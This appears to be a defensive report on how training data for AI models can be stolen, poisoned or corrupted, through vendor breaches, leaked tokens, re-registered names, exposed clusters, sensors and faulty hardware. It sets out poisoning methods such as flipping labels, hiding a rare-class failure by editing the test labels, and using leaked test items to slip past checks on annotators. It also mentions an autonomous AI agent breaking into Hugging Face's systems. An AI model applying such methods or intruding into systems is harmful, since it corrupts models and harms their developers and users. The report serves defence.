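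A second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program and got more customer data. On 9 November, Fireworks announced that the attackers had reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. This list was longer than the one in the first bulletin, perhaps because of the second intrusion, a closer look at the first, or both. A customer who relied on the first bulletin alone would have underestimated the damage.

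Fireworks blamed a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites research by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant showing that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. As of mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the attackers first obtained its internal credentials.

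Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks. David notes that none of the companies has confirmed in its statements that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

**Uber.** On 7 October, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off, and Uber cut its data connections two days later, when Fireworks told it about the breach. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) counts at least 7,870 affected people in three US states and reports that Uber has found no misuse of the data.

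The attackers who breached Fireworks AI took chat transcripts from Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts carried no label linking them to a person or company. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data, but Notion discovered that it had kept some. The transcripts could still reveal secrets that users had typed into them. On 17 November, Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* that Notion had found exposed keys for other companies' services.

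Cursor makes a programming tool in which AI agents read files, edit code and run commands. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held traces, which are step-by-step records of the agents' work. A trace can include the user's request, the code, each command and its output, and sometimes a password. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that attackers used the key to copy traces, mostly from 2025, and found some credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

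The attackers used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's business tools, where they found old source code, customer emails and more credentials. On 29 October they used one of the newly found credentials to replace copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on a server from which Cursor's users download add-ons. The altered copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor found no intrusion into the systems that run its product.

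### Was any of the data used for training?

The stolen Cursor traces have the clearest connection to training. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor was permitted to train models on them, though it does not say whether it did. Cursor says the traces were stored for "historical offline analysis", but it also calls Fireworks a training and inference vendor, so training is a plausible reason for sharing them. The traces would make useful training examples because they show how an agent worked through real programming tasks.

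The other two customers' data has a weaker connection to training. Notion used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to sort chats by subject so that customers could see how their staff used AI. The first batch of Notion data known to have leaked was synthetic test data. Bureau of AI's summary of the Uber notices mentions no use of drivers' details for training.

Fireworks' list suggests that some customers lost training data. The attackers reached datasets and incomplete model weights, which a training run produces before it finishes. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the exposed datasets as fragments. Fireworks found no impact on its Training SDK, one of its products for training models, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That finding does not cover other ways of training on its platform, and Fireworks has not named the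 customers whose datasets the attackers reached.

### Did the attackers alter anything?

Neither breach is known to have altered training data. The evidence against tampering is strongest for Cursor's traces, because the stolen key could be used to copy every trace but not to change any.

There is little evidence about whether attackers tampered with Mercor's data or Fireworks' datasets. The permissions of the credentials stolen from Mercor are not public. At Fireworks, the attackers ran their own program on development machines, so they could do more than read data there. The companies' statements describe exposed data, and none mentions comparing datasets with clean copies. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on a July intrusion that year, reports no evidence of tampering with public datasets.

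The attackers' apparent motives also make alteration less likely. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine such companies, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October. According to the public reports, the attackers searched for stored keys that gave access to AI models. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen keys to one of these breaches and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. Four days later, someone began using one of them heavily, making about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Attackers who resell model access would earn nothing by changing a customer's training data, but they could sell the same credentials to someone who wanted to change it.

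To alter the data as well as steal it, an attacker would have needed write access or a credential that led to it. In Cursor's case, the traces were read-only, but credentials inside them eventually let the attackers replace files elsewhere. If one of those credentials had given write access to a training set, the attackers could have poisoned it.

Customers may also give a vendor permission to change their files because it is convenient. Some customers of Qubole, a data platform, let its Amazon account into their own cloud accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that between 14 and 26 October, an attacker used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to enter several of these customer accounts and read stored data. Whether an intruder can also change files depends on the permissions each customer granted.

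The attacker would then have had to change the copy that the developer was going to download. Once a vendor has delivered a dataset, editing the vendor's copy has no effect unless the developer downloads it again. The best time for an attacker to make changes is between the last review and delivery, when nobody expects to read the records again.

The number of changes would not have been a serious obstacle. Rando and Tramèr's attack needed about 5% of the preference data. For a project with 10,000 comparisons, that is:

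0.05 × 10,000 = 500 comparisons

A program with write access could reverse 500 labels in less than a second. It could add a trigger to the prompts just as easily.

Notion deleted all its data from Fireworks on 4 November, two days before it learned that the attackers might have reached customer data. Deletion is a sensible response to a leak, but a developer worried that an intruder altered its data should first save a copy of the vendor's files and access logs. Without them, it may be impossible to tell what the intruder changed.

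### What a thief could do with project instructions

An attacker who steals a vendor's project instructions could use them to plan a later attack, even without gaining write access. The instructions describe what a good answer looks like, which mistakes lead to rejection and which subjects the developer wants to cover. The attacker could join the project as an annotator and write poisoned answers that meet every requirement. They could also look for subjects with few examples, where a few false records would make up a large share of the data on that subject.

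Leaked test items would be especially useful. Suppose a vendor hides 20 test questions among an annotator's tasks, and the annotator deliberately gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If they cannot recognise these questions and otherwise make no mistakes, their chance of getting all 20 right is:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

An annotator with a stolen list of the test questions could get all 20 right every time.

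If Lapsus$ does have Mercor's source code, identity documents and interview videos, these could also help an impostor. The code might show how Mercor assigns tasks and detects cheating. The documents and videos could help someone pass as an expert whom Mercor has already approved, without renting that expert's account. No one has reported either kind of misuse.

Stolen instructions lose value as projects end and developers revise their requirements. A vendor can speed this up by replacing its test items, changing how it assigns work and rechecking the identities of approved experts. It can also limit the next theft by giving each worker and supplier only the part of a project they need.

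### When competitors share a vendor

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used Mercor. They compete and keep their training methods secret, yet a single intruder at Mercor might be able to read instructions from several of them. An intruder who could change the files might also poison several companies' models at once.

Mercor's growth could widen the effects of another breach. Foody writes that Mercor uses the "same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure" for leading AI labs and other businesses, and presents this as an advantage. Mercor can apply what it learns from one customer's work to another's, but an attacker who compromised the shared system could affect both groups of customers.

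A breach can also interrupt the supply of data even if the data is undamaged. Meta chose to stop its projects with Mercor. Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets for some kinds of training, according to 杨, and Cursor moved all its model traffic to other suppliers. Zeabur, one of the nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, is closing because of its breach, so its customers have to move permanently.

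Large developers can handle such a pause more easily than small ones. Meta, for example, can also get annotators through its stake in Scale AI. A small company that had bought all its preference data from one vendor would have to find a new supplier, write new instructions and train new people. It might be tempted to keep using the breached vendor or to accept a replacement without checking it properly.

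Using two vendors reduces the risk of losing the whole supply but increases the risk that someone tampers with part of it. Suppose each vendor has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the two chances are independent:

both breached: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

at least one breached: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

If each vendor independently has a 10% chance of being breached, a developer with one vendor has a 10% chance of a breach that affects all its data. With two vendors, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that a breach affects at least some of the data rises to 19%. If each vendor supplies half of the preference data, either one controls far more than the 5% that changed Rando and Tramèr's models. A second vendor therefore protects against interruption much better than against poisoning.

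The 1% also depends on the vendors failing independently, which the LiteLLM attack makes doubtful. The same two releases affected thousands of companies, so two vendors with different owners, offices and annotators could both have installed one of them on the same morning. Before counting a second vendor as a backup, a developer should ask both for a list of the packages, cloud services and subcontractors they use, and look for names on both lists.

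## Where is the data stored, and who can change it there?

A dataset is usually stored in several places between collection and training, and anyone who can write to the copy the developer trains on can change the model. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways for strangers to overwrite files in such places, and one of these vulnerabilities stayed open for almost three years. None of the cases below is known to have led to altered training data.

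### Where the copies are

A developer normally keeps the main copy in cloud storage rented from a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The files sit in named containers, which Amazon calls buckets, and the owner decides who can read or write to each one. If the developer publishes the dataset, it also uploads a copy to a public hub such as Hugging Face. For training, the developer copies the data to a cluster, a group of machines that work together and often share a disk. The loading software may also keep a local copy, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to fetch the same files twice.

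An attacker who changes the copy on a hub affects everyone who downloads it afterwards, but not developers who already have the files. Changing the copy on a cluster's shared disk affects only one developer, but an attacker can do it after all filtering and review are finished. Caches are easy to forget, and if the software reuses cached files without comparing them with the main copy, an altered file can stay in use after someone has corrected the main copy.

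### Access tokens

Programs usually identify themselves to a storage service with an access token, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone with a copy of the token can do whatever it permits, so the damage from a leak depends on which files the token covers, whether it allows writing as well as reading, and when it expires.

Write access to the data poses a greater risk to the model than read access, because someone who only copies the records leaves the originals unchanged. With a write token for the finished files, an attacker could upload the 250 documents for a simple backdoor at once, instead of posting thousands of comments and hoping enough pass the filters.

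Read access can still lead to write access if the files contain other credentials, as Cursor's stolen traces did.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found a public Microsoft code repository with a link for downloading image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. This data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

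The link contained a token with full control, so anyone with the link could delete or overwrite any file in the account. The models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have replaced a model with one that took over other researchers' machines. Wiz mentions no sign that anyone did so.

The token first appeared in the repository in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after that date, someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it.

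An administrator cannot list the tokens of this type that are in circulation, because the user's browser creates each one by signing a link with the storage account's master key, and Microsoft's cloud keeps no record of this. To cancel one, the administrator has to replace the master key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. Wiz recommends tokens that depend on a central policy or expire within seven days, and a separate storage account for files shared with outsiders. A separate account would have protected the private files, but strangers could still have overwritten the public ones.

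### Tokens in public code and public datasets

Developers sometimes paste a token into a program while testing it and then publish the program with the token still in it. In November 2023, a researcher at the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. The search found 1,681 tokens that still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account.

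Lanyado confirmed this by creating an empty model repository in Meta's Llama account. The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Many owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day they heard about the problem.

Datasets can leak tokens too. Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The credentials included 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation. Another 223 tokens gave permission to change code on GitHub.

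A dataset that anyone can download may contain a key that gives access to someone else's dataset. In one case, a person pasted code containing an Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and about 18 copies of the key spread to other datasets. Deleting the conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M would not remove those copies, so the owner has to cancel the key.

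The Hugging Face tokens gave write access, but it is less clear what the cloud storage keys allowed. Of the 3,343 working Amazon keys, 907 could list the owner's buckets. Ayrey and colleagues looked only at information such as the buckets' sizes and settings and did not test whether the keys could change files. They also did not say which datasets the 237 write tokens could alter. The two scans covered different places and different kinds of credentials, so the much larger number in 2026 does not show that leaks have become more common.

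An intruder who got deep enough into a hub would not need its users' tokens to change the data stored there. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company found no sign that the machines it examined had been used to write to a database, but cautions that this does not prove the intruder lacked permission to write.

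### Names that strangers can register again

An attacker can sometimes control a download without a token by registering a name that its owner has given up, much like buying an expired web domain. When the owner of an Amazon bucket deletes it, someone else can create a bucket with the same name. Programs that still use the old address will then fetch whatever the new owner puts there.

Researchers at the security company watchTowr began looking for abandoned buckets in November 2024 and registered about 150 of them. Their report, *8 Million Requests Later*, puts the total cost at a little over $400. In two months they logged more than 8 million requests to the buckets, some from banks and from government and military networks.

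Once the researchers had registered a bucket, they could have answered each request to it with any file they chose. Their examples concern software updates, programs and disk images of whole computers, not training sets. Amazon later took over these buckets so that nobody else could use the names, but this does not protect other buckets that their owners abandon.

Hugging Face account names had the same weakness. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). If an owner just deletes an account, programs that request its models fail, which might prompt someone to investigate. But if the owner first transfers the models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so nobody has a reason to update their code.

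The redirect from an old account name stops working if a stranger registers that name and uploads a model under the same title. Programs that still use the old name then receive the stranger's model, and their users never see an error.

Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms offered models from accounts that no longer existed. Saraf and Balassiano registered the names of deleted accounts and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers. Both platforms ran the code. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google now checks for such models every day.

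The tests did not include datasets, but the attack would probably work on them too, because Hugging Face also identifies them by the owner's name and a title. A developer can prevent it by requesting a specific revision. A stranger's replacement would not contain that revision, so the download would fail instead of returning different data. The developer could also keep a private copy, which would remain available if the original disappeared.

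### Exposed clusters

Ray is free software that divides work, such as cleaning data or training a model, among many machines. Its designers meant it for closed networks, so by default anyone who can reach its control page can submit a program for the machines to run. Its maintainers warn users to restrict access, but not everyone does. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though some were decoys.

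They also described an attack campaign that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted cryptocurrency-mining programs and used Ray's own scheduling to spread them to every machine in a cluster. They limited the mining to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and they also stole database passwords. One compromised server was connected to a shared disk with a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

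The attackers could write to at least some of these machines, since they installed programs on them and in some cases gained full administrator control. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say whether the shared disk was writable, and they report no altered datasets. Changing a company's data would have earned the miners nothing and might have exposed them.

*New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, August 2026) attributed the campaign to TeamPCP because the campaign and the group shared web domains, servers and methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* identifies TeamPCP as the group behind the supply chain attacks of March 2026, including the one on LiteLLM. If the attribution is right, a group best known for stealing credentials had already controlled machines that held AI companies' data.

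### Poisoned Acoustics

An attacker with write access may need to change very few records. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. About 8,100 (84.4%) were of cars and only 260 (2.7%) of trucks. The rest were of trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Before training, a program turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment.

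Dahme relabelled some trucks in the training data as cars, left the recordings unchanged, and trained the network three times at each level of tampering.

| Labels changed | Share of dataset | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

With 48 false labels, the network classified almost every truck as a car, and its overall accuracy stayed the same. However, the training data contained only about 182 trucks, so the attack mislabeled 26% of them. In a dataset with 100,000 trucks, the same percentage would be 26,000 labels. The 192 changes in the last row exceed the number of trucks, so at that level practically every truck must have had the wrong label.

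In a second attack, Dahme also added a small white square to the spectrogram of each relabelled truck, to serve as a trigger. The network then misclassified 94.87% of test trucks both with and without the square, so the errors came from the false labels and not the trigger.

The unchanged accuracy in the first attack is hard to explain. If the original network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have reduced overall accuracy by:

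2.7% × 0.957 ≈ 2.6 percentage points

The original network may already have confused many trucks with something other than cars, such as buses. Dahme does not report how many trucks it classified correctly. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84.4% on the same mix of vehicles, so the network may have learned little about the rarer ones. The test was also small, since 94.87% is 37 out of 39 trucks. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and larger networks might respond differently.

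### How a rare class can fail unnoticed

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of attack, whatever the network. If an attack harms only one class, and that class makes up a share β of the test data, then:

fall in overall accuracy ≤ β

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are of ambulances, and it gets 90% right in every class. An attacker then relabels every ambulance in the training data as a van. The new model misses all 100 ambulances but does as well as before on everything else:

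before: 9,000 / 10,000 = 90.0%

after: (9,000 − 90) / 10,000 = 89.1%

Accuracy on ambulances has fallen from 90% to zero, but overall accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point. The developer might attribute the overall drop to ordinary variation between training runs.

The attacker can hide even this small fall by relabelling the ambulances in the test data too. If the model calls 90 of the 100 ambulances vans, the test now counts those 90 answers as correct, and overall accuracy is 90% again. Checking each class separately would reveal the attack if only the training labels had been changed. If the test labels had been changed too, the ambulance class would be missing from the results, which a developer should notice if they know which classes to expect. Keeping the test labels in separate storage, under a different person's control, would make it harder for an attacker to change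 both sets.

Dahme expects the same problem with other sensors, such as thermal cameras that rarely record pedestrians, but did not test them.

### Why the label file is such a good target

The table below gives Dahme's ratings, based on judgement rather than measurement, of how exposed each stage of such a pipeline is when nobody cryptographically signs the files. A signature lets the next stage check who approved a file and whether it has changed since.

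| Unsigned stage | Exposure to false labels | Exposure to a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | Low | High |
| Annotation files | High | Low |
| Manifest of spectrograms | High | High |
| Program that makes the spectrograms | Low | High |
| Split into training, validation and test data | High | Medium |
| Saved model | Not applicable | High |

Only the manifest is rated high for both attacks. An attacker with access to the label file could make the experiment's 48 changes just by replacing the word "truck" with "car". Attacking through the recordings would mean editing or replacing dozens of sound files so that they misled the model without sounding wrong to a reviewer. An attack on the labels leaves every recording genuine, so checking only the sound files will not reveal it.

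An attacker who can edit a manifest can also drop records, repeat them or point the manifest to different files. For text datasets, the equivalent is the list of files that the loader reads. An attacker could bring in a whole file of their own text by adding one line to that list.

Manifests are also harder to lock than recordings, which should never need to change after upload. Annotators and engineers correct labels all the time, so many people may have permission to edit the manifest, and a malicious edit will not stand out among the corrections.

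### Versioned storage, write-once storage and separate credentials

Versioned storage keeps the old copy of a file when someone replaces it. A developer who discovers tampering can compare the versions and restore the right one. But versioning does not prevent the change, and a program that loads the latest version will get the altered file. An attacker with enough permission can also delete the old versions.

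An attacker may not need to delete old versions, because many developers delete them after a while to save money. Suppose a developer keeps replaced files for 30 days. If an attacker alters the manifest on 15 March and the developer notices on 1 June, the original will have been gone since 14 April.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Even someone with a stolen write token cannot overwrite the file, which is why Dahme recommends storage that only allows additions. But it does not help if the file was already poisoned when the developer stored it. An attacker may also be able to add a new file and edit the training settings to use it instead of the original. The lock does not cover copies on a cluster or in a cache. If a person has the right to have their data deleted, the developer may not be able to comply until the lock expires.

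Separate credentials limit what a thief can do with any one of them. A training program only needs to read the data, so its token should not allow writing. An attacker who broke into a Ray cluster and found only a read token could steal the dataset but not change the main copy. They could still change the data in the cluster's memory or on its local disks, and the model would train on the altered version.

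Some people and programs need write access to the data. A labelling tool updates the manifest, for example, and a filter saves its results. A developer can restrict each of them to its own folder and give it a token that expires within hours, but an attacker who takes over the labelling tool can still change the labels.

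## Can the hardware change the data?

Hardware can change training data, and faulty processors at Meta have lost files without reporting an error. No attacker is publicly known to have altered a training set through hardware. Researchers have made sensors record things that never happened and flipped bits inside graphics cards, but they attacked systems in use or models that had already been trained. Attackers have also exploited flaws in the chips used to manage servers remotely, and these flaws could give them control over any data on the machine.

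### How interference gets into a recording

A sensor's electrical signal is weak, so an amplifier strengthens it and a filter removes noise before a converter turns it into numbers. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on each of these parts. A sensor can respond to signals outside its intended range, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound. It can also respond to the wrong kind of signal, as when a laser makes a microphone's membrane vibrate.

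Ultrasound works because amplifiers are slightly imperfect. For an input x, the output is roughly:

a₁x + a₂x²

Suppose someone plays two tones that people cannot hear, at 40 kHz and 41 kHz. Squaring their sum multiplies the tones together, which creates new tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies:

41 + 40 = 81 kHz

41 − 40 = 1 kHz

The filter removes the 81 kHz tone but keeps the 1 kHz tone, which is well within the range of speech. The recording then contains a sound that nobody in the room heard. With a more complicated signal, an attacker can insert spoken words.

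The table shows the longest ranges in the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed.

| Signal | Sensor | Effect | Longest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Microphone | False speech or noise | About 20 m |
| Laser | Microphone | False speech | 25 m |
| Sound or ultrasound | Motion sensor | False movement | 7.7 m |
| Laser | Light sensor | Overload | More than 10 m |

Electromagnetic interference usually has a much shorter range. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, placed a radio transmitter 5 to 20 centimetres from a camera and aimed it at the cable connecting the camera to a small computer. The cable acted as an antenna. The interference changed some pixels and removed whole rows, which left coloured stripes after the software reconstructed the picture.

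The team detects such attacks with pixels that many cameras already have. These pixels sit under a cover and should always read close to black, so a bright value suggests interference. If an attacker has a 90% chance of going unnoticed in each row and must alter 50 rows, their overall chance is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

This assumes the rows are independent. In the best case, the method missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms at the same rate. Ordinary image files leave out the covered pixels, so a developer would have to run the check on the camera's raw output.

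Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker can record the pulses and send them back late. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second and has to go there and back, so a delay of 100 billionths of a second makes an object seem farther away by:

0.3 × 100 / 2 = 15 metres

One current device can add up to 4,200 false points in any shape, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks. An attacker can also fire pulses so rapidly that they drown out the real reflections. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the recorded points then become almost random noise, from which nobody can recover the original scene.

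### Attacks on recordings made for training

Most of this research concerns systems in use. Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car for a few seconds could cause a crash, but the same few seconds would have little effect on a training set with thousands of hours of driving. To poison the training set, an attacker would have to be near the sensor while it was recording, and the altered recordings would have to get past reviewers and receive useful labels.

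The label depends on what the annotators can see. If they compare the lidar points with a camera image, they will probably notice a car that appears in only one. If they work from the lidar points alone, they may mark a street as empty when someone was crossing it. Jammed recordings are easier to recognise, and a developer would probably discard them, so jamming would interrupt the supply of data rather than poison it.

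Several studies combine poisoned training data with a physical trigger, but they add the poison digitally. In *LaserGuider* (2024), the attacker draws laser spots on training pictures and uses a real laser only later, to trigger the backdoor. Koffas and Conti (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, added inaudible tones to speech recordings. Poisoning less than 1% of the data was enough to create a backdoor that always worked, and the team then triggered it in an Android app by playing the tone over the air. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a variant in which the added sounds imitate what a microphone would record from ultrasound played nearby. This suggests an attacker could create such training examples with real ultrasound, but the study did not do so.

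Changing the scene is often easier than changing the sensor. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers used ordinary cameras that worked correctly to photograph people wearing real objects that served as triggers. The camera can also be the trigger. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, Qian (2023) built a model that gives a chosen wrong answer for photographs from one phone. This required a specially designed network and training method, so someone who controlled only the photographs could not have done it.

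The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists intercepting vehicle data during collection as a possible way to poison a model. None of these studies poisoned a training set by interfering with the sensor that recorded it.

### Sensors altered before delivery

An attacker in the supply chain could build the weakness into the sensor. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added small malicious circuits to 14 sensors of six basic types. A designer, factory, assembler or repair technician could have an opportunity to add one.

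In one design, the added circuit monitors the sensor's signal without disturbing it. A filter passes only a chosen frequency range, another part stores the peak strength, and a third checks whether that strength exceeds a threshold. If the signal lasts longer than a set time, the circuit takes over the sensor's output. The attacker makes that time longer than a typical factory test so that the test doesn't trigger the circuit. A second design makes the sensor more sensitive to interference by adjusting existing parts, and adds almost no new ones.

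The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average. Before a trigger was activated, the sensors' drift, background noise and response time differed from normal by less than 5% on average. A developer who tested a new camera or microphone under ordinary conditions would probably find nothing wrong.

The attacker still has to send the trigger signal while the sensor is recording. But some of the altered sensors kept giving a false value after the signal stopped, so a brief visit could spoil a long recording. A constant false reading should be easy to notice, and producing a plausible, changing one would take the attacker more effort. Wang and colleagues built the altered sensors themselves and did not use them to collect training data.

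### Processors that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. The cause is often a small manufacturing defect that affects results only at certain temperatures, under heavy load or with particular numbers.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case that could easily happen in a data pipeline. A program checked the size of each compressed file before unpacking it and skipped empty files. One of the processor's cores, the units that run programs independently, sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that were not empty, so the program skipped them and they went missing from the database.

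Meta's engineers eventually traced the fault to calculations such as this one:

1.1⁵³ ≈ 156, but the core returned 0

The same core correctly calculated 1.1⁵² as 142. A test with the wrong numbers would therefore have found nothing.

A similar fault in a text pipeline could make a long document look too short to keep, and the error would probably go unnoticed because length rules reject many other pages.

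Meta and Google have both published estimates of how common these faults are:

- Meta (2025) reports silent corruption at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices. The older figure for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays was one per million.
- Google found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, according to Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*.

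The two companies count different things, so their rates are hard to compare. Meta also does not say how often a faulty device makes a mistake. If one in a thousand processors were faulty, and the faults were independent, the chance of at least one among the 1,024 that trained Olmo 3 would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

Meta tests its machines regularly, but its most thorough checks take 45 to 60 days to cover all of them. At that pace, Olmo 3's 56-day run could have finished before the checks reached every processor. Meta also runs quicker tests alongside normal work, and these cover its machines within days.

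### What faulty processors do to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, with the same data and order of calculations, so any difference had to come from the fault.

At each step, training calculates a gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters. On the faulty machines, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size in the worst case. During pretraining, the models on these machines drifted away from those on healthy machines, yet their training error looked almost the same, so someone who watched only that figure would have missed the problem.

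The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on six sets of questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the differences in their answers were no larger than those caused by shuffling the data in a different order. But on one machine, the training error jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every test question wrong. The healthy machine's model scored 90.8% on the same test.

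Silent corruption also affects large commercial training runs. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two during Gemini's training.

Some methods can limit the damage during training. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates and repeat the latest step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, protect the calculations most vulnerable to errors, which lengthens training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

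These studies concern errors in training calculations on correct data. Repeating a training step would not help if a faulty processor had dropped or changed records during cleaning, because the repeated step would use the same damaged data. The errors were also accidental, and there is no known case of someone using a faulty processor to poison a training set.

### Random errors in memory and on disk

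Computers store data as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A bit flip changes one to the other. Suppose a token file contains the number 1,000, and the bit worth 1,024 flips from 0 to 1. The number becomes 2,024, and the model trains on an unrelated token at that position.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits calculated from the data. On the Nvidia workstation cards studied in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), each group of 16 bytes appears to have one extra byte. This is enough to correct any single flipped bit in the group, and to detect two flipped bits without correcting them. Three or more can cause a wrong correction, so the memory returns wrong data without a warning.

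Disks use error correction too, but sometimes an error is too large to repair. Suppose a disk has one unrecoverable error per 10¹⁵ bits read, and a developer reads 100 terabytes:

100 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bits

8 × 10¹⁴ / 10¹⁵ = 0.8 expected errors

The chance of at least one error is about 55%. Usually the disk returns a read error, and the storage system fetches another copy. An unrecoverable error is therefore more likely to interrupt the work than to change the dataset unnoticed.

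Even an unnoticed error would almost certainly be harmless to the model. The chance that one random error lands in a particular document of 2,000 bytes is:

(2,000 × 8) / (8 × 10¹⁴) = 1 in 50 billion

Random errors are also unrelated to one another. They would plant a backdoor only if they happened to put the same trigger and response into hundreds of documents. An attacker can choose which records to change and what to write, so 250 documents or a few dozen labels can matter when the same number of random errors would not.

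### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Rowhammer is a way to cause bit flips on purpose. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. Repeatedly opening one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and a bit can flip before the chip next refreshes them. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the affected row.

Researchers have known about this problem in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They caused eight bit flips in the parts of memory they tested and used them to damage five image-recognition models. A single flip reduced a model's accuracy by 56% to 80%.

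The attack altered the parameters of finished models and did not touch any training data. One flip did so much damage because of how computers store these numbers. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits set the number's scale, and flipping the highest of them can multiply a small number by 65,536:

0.5 × 65,536 = 32,768

If a bit flip changes one of a model's parameters, the model uses the altered value every time it processes a picture. A flip in the training data would usually change only one token or pixel among billions, so an attacker with only a few flips would do far more damage by targeting the model.

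The attack also required the attacker to run programs on the same card as the victim, which some cloud services allow, with error correction turned off. Nvidia recommended turning error correction on.

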